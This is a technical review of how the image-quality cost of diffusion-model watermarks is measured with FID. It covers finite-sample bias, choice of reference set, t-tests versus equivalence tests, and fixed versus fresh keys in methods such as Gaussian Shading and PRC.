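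We can't tell how much of an FID difference is noise without knowing how much clean models differ from each other. Wang trained two clean models in each MLP setting, which gives only a rough idea, and one in each UNet setting, which gives none. The average FIDs for the watermarked MLPs have margins of ±0.3 at 5,000 steps and ±0.1 at 10,000. Compared with the clean models, the watermarked ones had worse FID at 5,000 steps, by more than twice the margin, and better FID at 10,000, by four times the margin. Either these margins leave out much of the noise, or the watermark had different effects in the two settings. Wang also used a stronger watermark in the shorter runs (nominal strength 0.3) than in the longer ones (0.2). The stronger watermark had the worse FID ratio, which might be a coincidence but is also what we would expect if the watermark did harm.

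In the UNet comparison, the watermarked models also had more training than the clean model. Wang trained a clean UNet for 5,000 steps, then froze it and trained a small add-on for 500 more steps to insert the watermark. If the extra training improved the images, it could have offset damage from the watermark. A fairer comparison would give the clean model a similar add-on, trained for 500 steps without the watermark.

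These results are evidence against severe damage, since a watermark that ruined the images would have pushed the ratios far above 1. But they are too noisy to rule out a loss of several percent.

### How a ratio can hide harm

Even without any noise, a ratio near 1 can be misleading. FID computed from a finite number of images comes out too high on average, and this bias enters both scores. Suppose that with unlimited images the clean model would have an FID of 2 and the watermarked model an FID of 4, so the watermark doubles the distance from real photographs. If the image sets are small enough to add 20 to each score, the developer sees 22 and 24, and the ratio is

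24 / 22 ≈ 1.09

instead of 2. The difference between the scores is still 2. In general, with true values C and W and a shared bias b, the ratio is (W + b)/(C + b), which approaches 1 as b grows whatever the watermark does.

This may matter for Wang's MNIST scores, which used only 1,000 real images. If, hypothetically, 5 points of each score in the first row were bias, the true values would be 2.4 and 3.1, and the ratio would be 1.29 instead of 1.10. A reader can't work out the actual bias from the ratio.

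The ratio is also smaller when the model is already far from the reference set for other reasons. On CIFAR-10, Wang's worst watermarked model had an FID 0.8 points above the clean model's, a ratio of 1.03. The same increase from a clean FID of 1.81 would give a ratio of 1.44. FID ratios from different models or image sets are therefore not comparable, and a paper that reports a ratio should also give both scores.

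Taking the difference between the watermarked and clean models' FIDs cancels the bias in FID only if that bias is the same for both sets of images. A watermark that makes images less varied can change the bias.

### Comparing watermarked images with clean ones

In their main comparison, Yossef and colleagues computed the FID between watermarked and clean images, without using photographs. They generated 10,000 images of each kind with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same 1,000 COCO captions for both sets and ten images per caption. They kept the key fixed, as a company would, because their proof only covers an average over keys.

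This score would be above zero even for a watermark that did nothing, because two finite sets of clean images differ by chance. They therefore also measured the FID between two clean sets, which was 4.64. A watermark's relative FID is its score divided by this baseline. In a separate experiment, they scored 5,000 images for each method against 5,000 COCO photographs, alongside a clean control with the same settings. The table gives both results for their own watermark, which picks one of several candidate images, and for three seed-based watermarks. One of these is SEAL, which encodes information about the image's caption in the seed.

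| Watermark | FID to clean images | Minus baseline | Relative FID | Change in FID to COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yossef and colleagues, 8 candidates | 4.75 | 0.11 | 1.024 | −0.38% |
| Yossef and colleagues, 16 candidates | 5.04 | 0.40 | 1.086 | −1.82% |
| Yossef and colleagues, 32 candidates | 5.22 | 0.58 | 1.125 | −1.22% |
| Gaussian Shading | 5.42 | 0.78 | 1.168 | +0.05% |
| Tree-Ring | 5.61 | 0.97 | 1.209 | −0.16% |
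| SEAL | 6.88 | 2.24 | 1.483 | +1.78% |

Every watermark has a higher FID than the clean-image baseline. For the candidate-based watermark, FID rises with the number of candidates. This fits the theory, since using a key to select from 32 images can skew the content more than selecting from 8. The scores for this method are averages over ten keys, so an individual key could do better or worse. The smallest gap, 0.11, is hard to interpret because there is only one baseline figure, with no indication of how much it would vary with new clean images.

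The comparison with photographs shows much less. Gaussian Shading's FID is 24.907, against 24.894 for its clean control, so the watermark appears to leave quality unchanged. Four of the six watermarks appear to improve the model. The candidate-based watermark with 16 candidates lowered FID by 0.49 points, slightly more than SEAL raised it.

The clean controls in that experiment had FIDs of 24.894 for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, 25.201 for SEAL, and 26.943 for the candidate-based watermark. The gaps between these controls are larger than most of the watermark effects, and the widest gap is about four times the largest effect. With 16 candidates, the candidate-based watermark had an FID of 26.453, which is 1.8 percent better than its own control but 6 percent worse than Gaussian Shading's control. A developer who takes the clean FID from another paper, or from an earlier run with slightly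 different settings, could easily reverse the result.

### Why the reference set matters so much

The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so we can picture each set of images as a point. To keep the picture simple, suppose that only the means of the features differ. Let d be the distance from the photographs to the clean images, and suppose the watermark moves the images a distance δ, at an angle θ to the direction that leads straight away from the photographs. Then

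FID between watermarked and clean images = δ²

FID between watermarked images and photographs = d² + δ² + 2dδ cos θ

The first score depends only on how far the watermark moved the images. The second also depends on the direction in which they moved.

For example, a clean model might have an FID of 25 to photographs, so d = 5, and a watermark might have δ² = 0.78, which is Gaussian Shading's excess over the baseline. The watermarked images' FID to photographs is 34.6 if the watermark moves them directly away from the photographs, 16.9 if it moves them directly towards the photographs, and 25.78 if it moves them at a right angle. If the movement is tilted about five degrees from the right angle towards the photographs, FID stays at 25 and the watermark seems to have no effect.

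An unchanged FID to photographs therefore puts only a very loose limit on how much the output has changed. In this example, a watermark could in principle move the images to the opposite side of the photographs, where their FID would still be 25 to the photographs but 100 to the clean images. No realistic watermark would go that far, but an unchanged score means only that the images are about as far from photographs as before, and they may now differ from them in another way. RivaGAN's better-than-clean score on Stable Diffusion makes sense as a small movement that happened to be partly towards COCO.

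Direction may not fully explain Gaussian Shading's two results, because the experiments also differed in the number of images and the number made for each caption. Gunn and colleagues also used both kinds of reference set and saw a similar contrast. Against COCO photographs, Tree-Ring raised FID by 0.95 and Gaussian Shading by 1.53. Against 8,000 clean generations, the rises were 5.26 and 6.47. The PRC watermark raised the two scores by only 0.20 and 0.27. StegaStamp, a post-hoc watermark that visibly blurs images, raised FID by about 3.5 against both. Gunn and colleagues used COCO captions for one comparison and more elaborate, artistic prompts for the other, so the prompts may account for some of the gap.

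For a developer who wants to show fidelity, a good FID to photographs is no substitute for a comparison with clean output.

### Subtracting the baseline or dividing by it

Yossef and colleagues divide each watermark's FID by the clean-versus-clean baseline. One could also subtract the baseline, as in the third column of their results above. Both methods rank the six watermarks in the same order, but subtraction makes the proportional differences between them look larger. SEAL's relative FID is only 27 percent higher than Gaussian Shading's, while its excess over the baseline is almost three times as large.

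The excess measures the size of the watermark's effect better than relative FID does, because the baseline comes mostly from having too few images. With more images, the baseline shrinks and relative FID grows even though the watermark has not changed. Suppose Gaussian Shading's true FID to clean output is 0.78. With a baseline of 4.64, its relative FID is 1.17. If the developer generated enough images to bring the baseline down to 0.46, relative FID would be about 2.7. A watermark can therefore look nearly harmless by relative FID in a small study because the baseline is large.

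Gunn and colleagues generated only 500 images for their quality tests, and even their clean images had an FID of 63.46 to other clean images from the same model. Gaussian Shading scored 69.93, so its relative FID was 1.10. That ratio is lower than the 1.168 that Yossef and colleagues found, although the difference of 6.47 is about eight times theirs.

Subtraction is also inexact because it assumes that watermarked images have the same finite-sample bias as clean ones. This is doubtful for a method like Gaussian Shading, which reduces the variety of images for a prompt. If the watermark's effect is small, the difference can also be negative by chance. It is best to report the raw score, the baseline and the number of images, so that readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio, and to repeat the baseline with several independent clean sets to show how much it varies.

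### Luminark's result for the PRC watermark

With 50,000 images and a model that closely matches its reference set, both the bias and the clean FID are small, so even modest effects should be visible. In *Luminark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test of their own watermark on nine image generators trained on ImageNet. The provider divides the image into 64 patches and secretly chooses whether each should be brighter or darker than a threshold. The program steers the image towards this pattern during generation and starts again if too few patches match it. For each experiment, they fixed one watermark, generated 50,000 images, computed FID against real images, and averaged over 20 repetitions.

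Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark could be tested on only three of the nine generators, the EDM2 diffusion models, because the other six do not start from a Gaussian seed in the way these methods need.

| Model | Clean FID | Luminark | PRC watermark | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-XS | 3.53 | 4.40 | 6.88 | 6.99 |
| EDM2-L | 2.06 | 2.72 | 5.00 | 5.08 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 2.13 | 4.60 | 4.87 |

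Xu and colleagues conclude that Luminark preserves quality far better than its rivals, which "nearly double" the clean FID. Its advantage is clear on these three models, but its results are weaker on the other six. On MAR-Huge, Luminark also doubled FID, from 1.55 to 3.09, though they describe its differences as generally around 1.0. The same result can sound more or less serious depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio.

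PRC raised FID by about 3 points on all three models, which is surprising because its undetectability implies that FID should not change. Chance is not a plausible explanation for rises this large with 50,000 images and 20 repetitions, especially when the clean model's FID is as low as 1.81.

The most likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues reused one codeword for all 50,000 images. The PRC theorem requires a new codeword, and so a new string of signs, for every image, even though the key stays the same. With a single codeword, the signs never change and the method becomes almost the same as Gaussian Shading with a repeated key and nonce. The two methods should then have similar FIDs, and their FIDs differ by at most 0.27 on any of the three models.

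The description of the experiment also suggests that Xu and colleagues reused a single PRC codeword. They write that they kept one watermark fixed, whereas the earlier papers drew a new one for each image, and they treat this difference as a matter of how many keys a provider can store. This is a fair description of the public code for Gaussian Shading, but not of the PRC experiments, in which Gunn and colleagues reused one key for many images and changed only the codeword. Xu and colleagues also describe the PRC watermark's signature as the signs of the noise. If they treated those signs as the watermark and kept them fixed, they were reusing a codeword.

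They also drew a new watermark for every image, and all the methods then had FIDs close to the clean model's. This makes some other explanations less likely. For example, if the seeds had been scaled wrongly for EDM2, new watermarks would have had the same fault and FID would have stayed high.

Still, the cause is not established. Xu and colleagues do not say whether "watermark" means the key or the codeword in their PRC experiment, and an error in handling a fixed key could produce the same scores. Their test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not help identify the cause. With 30,000 COCO images, the clean FID was 26.83, and all three watermarks improved on it, with 26.33 for PRC, 26.27 for Gaussian Shading and 26.00 for Luminark. Yossef and colleagues also saw almost no change in Gaussian Shading's FID to COCO photographs under a fixed key, so a reused codeword could easily go unnoticed in such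 a comparison.

Anyone with the original code could find out whether the codeword was reused by running the two-seed check that exposes Gaussian Shading. The average product would be about 0.64 if the codeword was reused and close to zero if not. Until someone runs this check, the high FIDs are not good evidence against the PRC watermark as Gunn and colleagues designed it.

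## Significance tests on repeated FID scores

Several watermarking papers compute FID many times with and without the watermark, then apply a t-test to account for chance variation. The test compares the difference between the two average scores with the spread of the individual scores.

### The t-test on FID

Yang and colleagues set the pattern with Gaussian Shading. For each watermark they generated 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, divided them into ten batches of 5,000, and computed the FID of every batch against 5,000 COCO photographs. They did the same without a watermark. Let m_w and m_c be the average FIDs of the watermarked and clean batches, s_w and s_c their standard deviations, and n the number of batches on each side. Then

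t = |m_w − m_c| / √(s² × 2/n), where s² = (s_w² + s_c²)/2

The null hypothesis is that the long-run average FID is the same with and without the watermark. The t-value is the difference between the two sample means divided by the standard error of that difference. With ten batches in each group, a t-value above 2.101 is significant at the 0.05 level.

| Watermark | FID (mean ± standard deviation) | Change from clean | t |
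|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.23 ± 0.18 | | |
| Gaussian Shading | 25.20 ± 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Stable Signature | 25.45 ± 0.18 | +0.22 | 2.48 |
| Tree-Ring | 25.43 ± 0.13 | +0.20 | 2.58 |
| DwtDct | 24.97 ± 0.19 | −0.26 | 3.03 |
| DwtDctSvd | 24.45 ± 0.22 | −0.78 | 8.25 |
| RivaGAN | 24.24 ± 0.16 | −0.99 | 12.29 |

Stable Signature retrains the model's decoder so that every image carries the mark. DwtDctSvd is a variant of DwtDct. Only Gaussian Shading has a t-statistic below 2.101, which Yang and colleagues take as indirect confirmation that it is lossless.

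RivaGAN has the largest t-value and the best FID in the table. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so a large t means that FID changed, but not in which direction. A reader who sees only the t-values would think RivaGAN was the most harmful of the six.

Later papers adopted the procedure. In *TraceMark-LDM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a watermark that encodes a message by rearranging the values of an ordinary Gaussian seed. They also used ten sets of 5,000 images, and concluded that the watermark has negligible impact because their t-value of 0.773 was below the threshold of 2.101. *ShapeMark* (2026) uses the same test with ten image sets per group.

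Readers can check a t-value only if the paper makes clear which statistic its margins of error represent. Luo and colleagues report a spread of 0.02 for the clean model and 0.03 for their own. If these were standard deviations, the 0.06 difference in mean FID would give a t-value of about 5, which is clearly significant. The t-value they report, 0.773, makes sense only if the spreads are variances.

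### Fresh keys or one fixed key

Gunn and colleagues disputed what Gaussian Shading's good score means, because the public code suggested that Yang and colleagues had drawn a new key for every image, which avoids the repeated signs. Gunn's group thought this was inconsistent with the intended use, so they made all their own Gaussian Shading images with one random key. On their set of elaborate prompts, these images had an FID of 69.9, compared with 63.5 for clean output.

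Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, read the code the same way but reached the opposite conclusion. They think Gaussian Shading should be run with a new nonce or key for each image, and they regard the fixed setting as a misconception that arose because the original paper was unclear on the matter. Their team overlaps with that of Thietke and colleagues, who repaired the proof. The original paper's list of limitations mentions key handling only in a remark that stream ciphers need "proper key usage and management".

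Both experiments are legitimate, but they describe different products. The 2024 FID scores apply when the provider draws a new nonce for every image, which requires extra storage and searching. Detection is simple if the provider fixes the key and nonce, but the 2024 scores do not cover that case, so nobody should advertise them together with simple detection.

In *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), Yang and colleagues accept that the original method needs a unique key for each image, and they call managing these keys a significant challenge. Their new version splits the seed in two. One half carries a pseudorandom codeword that encodes a fresh 32-bit random number. The provider combines this number with a private key to encrypt the other half, so the signs change with every image while the private key stays the same.

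Yang and colleagues also reran the original method, Gaussian Shading, with the encryption held fixed. Its FID was 25.15 ± 0.16, and the t-value of 1.005 was still below the cut-off for significance. Their text nevertheless lists Gaussian Shading among the methods that significantly affect the model, and their tests of the seeds support that claim. They generated 80,000 seeds under a fixed key and message, and the seeds failed all five tests of whether they followed a Gaussian. In one test, the largest gap between the observed and the Gaussian cumulative curves was 0.5, exactly what a value that always keeps the same sign would produce.

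A third experiment did find an effect on FID. *T2SMark* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shares four authors with the original Gaussian Shading paper but has a different first author. It reports ten trials, each using its own fixed key and message for 1,000 images to imitate a different user. FID to COCO photographs was 58.14 ± 1.19 with Gaussian Shading and 56.81 ± 0.48 for clean output (t = 3.08). The rise of 1.32 is close to the 1.53 that Gunn and colleagues found on COCO with one key.

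### Gunn and colleagues' quality table

Gunn and colleagues published standard errors for both clean and watermarked output, so readers can do the significance calculation themselves. Besides FID they reported the Inception Score and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Higher is better for both. For Gaussian Shading on COCO, the calculation is

(77.93 − 76.40) / √(0.217² + 0.312²) = 1.53 / 0.38 ≈ 4.0

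The table shows the change from clean output for the three seed-based watermarks. The brackets give the size of that change in combined standard errors. "Artistic" refers to the set of elaborate prompts.

| Score | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring | PRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, COCO | +1.53 (4.0) | +0.95 (2.7) | +0.20 (0.5) |
| FID, artistic | +6.47 (23.1) | +5.26 (17.8) | +0.27 (0.6) |
| CLIP, COCO | −0.0026 (0.7) | +0.0003 (0.1) | −0.0019 (0.4) |
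| CLIP, artistic | +0.0013 (0.6) | −0.0155 (7.0) | +0.0027 (1.2) |
| Inception Score, COCO | −0.48 (3.3) | −0.14 (0.8) | −0.07 (0.3) |
| Inception Score, artistic | −0.19 (1.7) | −0.08 (0.6) | +0.00 (0.0) |

Gunn and colleagues highlight scores more than three standard errors from the original. Tree-Ring's FID on COCO is borderline. It lies 3.0 standard errors away if we use only the clean model's standard error, and 2.7 if we combine that with Tree-Ring's. The combined standard error is the right one for comparing two noisy averages.

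All of these ratios depend on standard errors that may be too small. Gunn and colleagues generated 500 images for each method and calculated FID and CLIP scores "over five-fold cross-validation", without explaining how they formed the folds. If they split the images into five separate groups of 100, the five scores are roughly independent. If each fold instead left out one group and kept the other 400 images, any two folds share 300 images. That overlap makes the scores more alike, so the usual formula for independent scores underestimates the standard error.

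Under the jackknife, a standard method for leave-one-group-out scores, the standard error with g groups would be about g − 1 times the usual one, or four times as large here. Gaussian Shading's ratio on COCO would fall from 4.0 to 1.0 and Tree-Ring's from 2.7 to 0.7, and neither would be significant. On the artistic prompts, the ratios would still be 5.8 and 4.4.

The FID scores suggest that the folds may overlap. Small image sets inflate FID, and Yang, Fang and colleagues got 57 for clean output even with 1,000 images. A score of 76 looks too low for groups of only 100, though the two experiments also used different settings. The evidence that a fixed key harms Gaussian Shading is therefore solid on the artistic prompts, while on COCO the ten trials in *T2SMark* are safer evidence.

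### Why a small t-value does not show equality

The t-value depends on the number of batches as well as on the watermark. Tree-Ring failed the 2024 test, which used ten batches per side, with a t-value of 2.58. With five per side and the same averages and spreads, t would have been 1.83, below the cut-off of 2.306 for that many batches, and Tree-Ring would have passed. Yet Yang and colleagues write that a lower t-value makes the null hypothesis more probable, and later researchers rank watermarks accordingly, with the smallest t-value in bold.

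A noisy score also makes passing easier. In the 2024 paper, Stable Signature lowered the CLIP score by 0.0007 and passed with a t-value of 0.71. Its scores varied between batches more than four times as much as the clean model's. If they had varied only as much as the clean model's, the same drop would have given a t-value of about 2.6 and failed.

Ranking by t is uninformative among watermarks that pass the test. With ten batches per side, t exceeds 0.69 half the time even if the watermark has no effect. The order of Gaussian Shading++ (0.1597) and PRC (0.1636) in the 2025 paper is therefore due to chance.

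A confidence interval is more useful than a significance test alone because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data. Suppose a developer runs FID five times with the watermark and five times without, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.19, and the 95 percent interval extends 2.306 × 0.19 ≈ 0.44 points on either side of the estimate. An observed difference of 0.1 would be far from significant, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to +0.54. If the watermark raised FID by 0.4, the observed difference would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

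If Gunn and colleagues' folds are treated as independent, the same calculation for PRC on COCO gives an interval from about −0.8 to +1.2, which includes a rise larger than the 0.95 they measured for Tree-Ring. PRC may well have no effect on FID, but this comparison can't establish that.

*T2SMark* reports a non-significant FID result for watermarked images that did differ from clean ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model, Gaussian Shading with fixed keys had a t-value of only 1.50 for FID. Yet a classifier that Yang, Fang and colleagues trained on the watermarked images distinguished them from clean ones with 99.1 percent accuracy.

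### Testing for equivalence

A developer who wants evidence that a watermark is harmless can use an equivalence test, which reverses the roles of the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a margin Δ stated before the experiment, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Let d be the observed difference (watermarked minus clean) and SE its standard error. The watermark passes if

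(d + Δ)/SE > t* and (Δ − d)/SE > t*

where t* is the one-sided 5 percent cut-off, 1.86 for five runs a side and 1.73 for ten. The first inequality rules out a drop in FID of Δ or more, and the second rules out a rise of Δ or more. Together they are the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

In the example with five runs a side, the 90 percent interval extends 0.35 points each way. With a margin of 0.5, the watermark passes only if the observed difference is within about 0.15 of zero. Even a watermark with no effect would pass only a little over half the time. With nine runs a side, it would pass about 90 percent of the time. Having too few runs now makes the watermark more likely to fail, so the developer has a reason to collect more.

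None of these papers set a margin, but their published averages and spreads show how a test with a margin of 0.5 would have turned out. All the FIDs in the table are measured against COCO photographs.

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Significant in a t-test? | Within ±0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading, fresh keys (Yang and colleagues) | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.13 | No | Yes |
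| Tree-Ring (Yang and colleagues) | +0.20 | +0.08 to +0.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian Shading, ten fixed keys (Yang, Fang and colleagues) | +1.32 | +0.62 to +2.03 | Yes | No |
| PRC, ten fixed keys (Yang, Fang and colleagues) | +0.08 | −0.25 to +0.42 | No | Yes |
| PRC, one fixed key (Gunn and colleagues) | +0.20 | −0.57 to +0.97 | No | No |

The two tests often disagree. Tree-Ring changes FID detectably, but by less than the margin. Both PRC comparisons look like successes in a t-test, but only one was precise enough to support the claim. The data for Gaussian Shading with fresh keys are stronger than the 2024 paper's own argument, since they limit any change in average FID to about 0.2 points.

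Choosing Δ is the hard part because FID has no natural threshold, and a margin of 0.5 is only an illustration. One sensible approach is to measure how much FID changes under a modification the developer already accepts, such as saving images at a slightly lower JPEG quality, and to require the watermark to change it less. The developer should fix the number of images and the reference set along with the margin, because half a point means something different when the clean score is 76 than when it is 25. The second inequality is enough if only harm matters, but a claim of fidelity needs both, because a drop in FID is also a change in the output.

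### What to repeat

More runs narrow the confidence interval only for the factors that vary between runs. Ten batches made with one key show how FID varies between sets of images under that key, but not how it varies between keys.

The trials in *T2SMark* allow a rough estimate of the second kind of variation. The clean model's standard deviation was 0.48 and Gaussian Shading's was 1.19. If ordinary batch noise is the same for both, differences between keys account for a standard deviation of

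√(1.19² − 0.48²) ≈ 1.09

FID points. Yang, Fang and colleagues point out that users with different keys could get images of different quality.

Now suppose a developer had made all ten batches with a single key. The standard error calculated from the batches would be about 0.48/√10 ≈ 0.15, but the key itself could easily be a point better or worse than a typical one. With K keys and B batches for each, the variance of the average is

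σ²(key)/K + σ²(batch)/(K × B)

Additional batches shrink only the second term. Ten keys with one batch each give a standard error of about 0.38, which is larger than 0.15 but valid for keys in general.

This may explain why the fixed-key rerun in *Gaussian Shading++* found no effect. Its FIDs varied about as much between batches as the clean model's, but they should have varied more if every batch had used a different key. If all ten batches used the same sign pattern, Yang and colleagues tested only one key, and a key whose FID is 1.4 points better than average would not be unusual. The comparison with *T2SMark* is only approximate because the batches in *Gaussian Shading++* were five times as large.

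A developer should choose what to repeat based on the claim being tested. If a company will use one key for everything, testing many batches under that key is enough. If each user gets a separate key or message, the company should sample users and report the worst results as well as the average, because the average can hide users whose keys degrade their images more. If every image gets a fresh nonce, each batch already averages over thousands of sign patterns.

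Testing a watermark that is trained into the model requires repeating the training. If all ten batches for Stable Signature came from one retrained decoder, the t-value of 2.48 applies only to that decoder, and another training run might give a different result.

The clean scores should also come from new runs. In *Gaussian Shading++*, the clean FID and the scores of five older watermarks are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so the new results were apparently compared with an old control. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) also compares its scores with clean ones from an earlier paper, so a change of settings could be mistaken for an effect of the watermark. That experiment generated 100 images for each of only 100 prompts, so it gives little idea of how results would vary with other prompts. A better design runs the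 same prompts with and without the watermark, on the same software, and analyses the difference within each pair of batches. Pairing removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others.

### Many metrics and many models

Gunn and colleagues compared nine watermarks with clean output on three metrics and two prompt sets, which makes 54 comparisons. If none of the watermarks had an effect, a significance cut-off of 0.05 would still produce about 2.7 false alarms on average. Their cut-off of three standard errors is stricter, but with only five scores per group it would still produce about one.

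The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 54 tests, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.0009, and with five independent scores on each side, a difference must exceed about 5.1 standard errors to be significant. Gaussian Shading's difference of 23.1 standard errors on the artistic prompts would still be significant, but its 4.0 on COCO would not. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly more powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/54, the next with 0.05/53, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off.

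These corrections suit a researcher who wants to show that a watermark does harm. They give a developer who hopes to find none a perverse incentive to add metrics, because each additional metric makes damage harder to detect. Adding twenty irrelevant scores to the evaluation could make a significant loss of quality non-significant.

Equivalence tests avoid this problem if the developer claims that the watermark is harmless on every metric and requires it to pass every test. Each test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a watermark whose effect on that metric reaches the margin, so the chance of wrongly passing all of them is also at most 5 percent, and no correction is needed. However, requiring every test to pass makes a harmless watermark more likely to fail. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53 percent chance of passing all six.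 The developer does need a correction when trying several models or watermark settings and advertising whichever one passes.

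## Why FID is unreliable on small image sets

Repeating an FID measurement shows how much the score varies from run to run, but it doesn't reveal FID's finite-sample bias, because every run shares it. Averaging the runs doesn't reduce this bias either. Yang and colleagues' average over ten batches of 5,000 images has the same bias as a single 5,000-image score, even though the batches total 50,000 images.

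Sampling error biases FID when there are too few generated images or too few reference images. Tiny images, such as the 28 × 28 pixel digits of MNIST, cause a different problem that adding more images doesn't solve, because the Inception network that FID uses learned its features from much larger photographs.

### How sampling error becomes bias

In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out that estimated FID can never be negative, so when two distributions are identical and their true FID is zero, sampling error can only raise the estimate. They compared the real photographs in CIFAR-10's training and test sets. With 10,000 images from each, FID was still about 8.1 and falling as the sets grew. For comparison, Gaussian Shading with a fixed key raised FID by 6.5 in Gunn and colleagues' worst case.

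With a single feature, the bias is negligible. Suppose the feature has variance 1, the reference distribution is known exactly, and the generator matches it perfectly. With n generated images, sampling error in the mean adds 1/n to the expected FID, and sampling error in the standard deviation adds about 1/(2n). For 1,000 images, the total is about 0.0015.

The trouble comes from having 2,048 features and all the correlations between them. Take d Gaussian features, each with variance 1 and none correlated, so that the true covariance is the identity matrix I. The generator again matches the reference perfectly, but the covariance estimated from n images is I + H, where H is sampling error. If H has eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, the covariance term of FID becomes

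Σ (√(1 + hᵢ) − 1)² ≈ ¼ Σ hᵢ²

because √(1 + h) is close to 1 + h/2 when h is small. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. Each of the d diagonal entries of H has an expected square of about 2/n, and each of the d(d − 1) others has about 1/n. The expected bias is therefore about

¼ × [2d + d(d − 1)]/n = d(d + 1)/(4n)

The covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and with n images, the error in estimating each one adds 1/(2n) to FID's bias. Inception's features give 2.1 million entries, so with 50,000 images these errors add about 21 points, while errors in the mean add only 0.04.

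This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because real Inception features have unequal variances. It uses results from *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also covers unequal variances. For two axes of the cloud with variances a and b, the error in their covariance adds ab/[(a + b)n] to FID. This is never more than the smaller variance divided by n, so axes along which the images hardly vary add very little. On images from seven ImageNet generators, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary FID was off by an average of 0.63 points at 50,000 images and 3.59 at 10,000.

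### Fewer images than features

A set of 1,000 images spans at most 999 dimensions around its mean, just as three points always lie in a plane, so its covariance matrix has rank at most 999. The set shows no variation in the other 1,049 directions of the feature space, even if the population it came from varies there, and FID counts this as a real lack of variety.

In the identity example, each empty direction adds (0 − 1)² = 1 to the score, for a sum of 1,049. The total estimated variance is still right on average, but it all lies in the other 999 directions, so their variances average about 2 instead of 1. These directions add roughly another 370. The formula d(d + 1)/(4n) no longer applies because it assumes small errors.

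The effect is much smaller for real features, again because they have little variance in many directions. But it helps explain why Gunn and colleagues' 500 clean images had an FID of 63 against other clean images from the same model.

A set of 2,049 images is still too small. The covariance matrix can have full rank at that size, but its entries are still poor estimates. In the identity example, the bias is about 220 points even with 5,000 images.

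### Why equal sample sizes are not enough

Generating equal numbers of watermarked and clean images and subtracting one FID score from the other doesn't reliably remove the bias, because the bias can differ between models. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case where this comparison gives the wrong answer. They used two artificial distributions with 2,048 features, replaced negative values with zero to imitate Inception's output, and compared both with a reference whose mean and covariance they knew exactly.

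| | True FID | FID from 50,000 samples | FID from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1,123.0 | 1,133.7 | 1,128.0 |
| Second distribution | 1,114.8 | 1,136.2 | 1,126.4 |

In a comparison of two distributions with a reference, the second was closer by 8.2 FID points. But at 50,000 samples, bias raised its FID by 21.4 points and the first's by only 10.7, so the second looked worse in all 100 trials. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so the wrong ranking would have been highly significant in a t-test. At 100,000 samples, the ranking was right in every trial.

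Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain why the bias differs between models. FID is a curved function of averages estimated from N images. When a noisy estimate goes into a curved function, the errors above and below the true value don't cancel, which leaves

expected FID = true FID + K/N + smaller terms

K depends on how much the generator's features vary, so the effect of sample size on FID differs between models. When Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several generators, they got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Those slopes are hard to compare because the generators produced different kinds of image. Two separately trained networks with the same architecture provide stronger evidence, because their FID ranking reversed as N changed.

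A watermark that makes images less varied could improve the measured FID, because less varied images also have a smaller bias. In the identity example with 10,000 images, a perfect generator would score about 105. If a watermark reduces the standard deviation of every feature by 3 percent, the true FID rises from 0 to 2,048 × 0.03² ≈ 1.8, but the bias falls by about 3.2. The watermarked model would therefore score about 1.3 points better than the perfect one. Bińkowski and colleagues proved a one-dimensional version of this result, in which a slightly too narrow distribution gets a lower average FID than an exact copy of the reference.

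How much this matters in practice is less clear than Chong and Forsyth suggest when they advise against ever comparing generators at a fixed N. Chen and colleagues' seven ImageNet models included GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, yet their errors were similar, with a standard deviation between models of 0.13 points at 10,000 images and 0.03 at 50,000. Equal sample sizes would therefore have cancelled most of the bias. A watermark usually changes a model less than a different architecture does, so the bias may cancel even more fully in a watermark test. But 0.13 points is about as large as the smallest watermark effect that Yossef and colleagues measured, 0.11 points, also with 10,000 images. Equal sample sizes are enough to detect an effect of several points, but not to rule out one of a tenth of a point.

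### Small error bars around the wrong number

Chen and colleagues worked out how fast the bias and the noise shrink. They assume Gaussian features, a known reference distribution, and a scale on which no direction has variance above 1. In the worst case, with d features and n images,

bias is of order d²/n

variance is of order d/n + d²/n²

"Of order" leaves out constant factors, such as the ¼ in the identity example. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, grows only as √d when n is large, while the bias grows as d². With thousands of features, the standard deviation can therefore be tiny compared with the bias.

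Repeated FID scores on small image sets can agree closely and still be far from the true FID. A confidence interval built from batches of 5,000 images estimates the average FID at that sample size, so adding batches narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the true FID. An equivalence test has the same limit, because it may show that two 5,000-image scores differ by less than half a point when the true scores differ by more.

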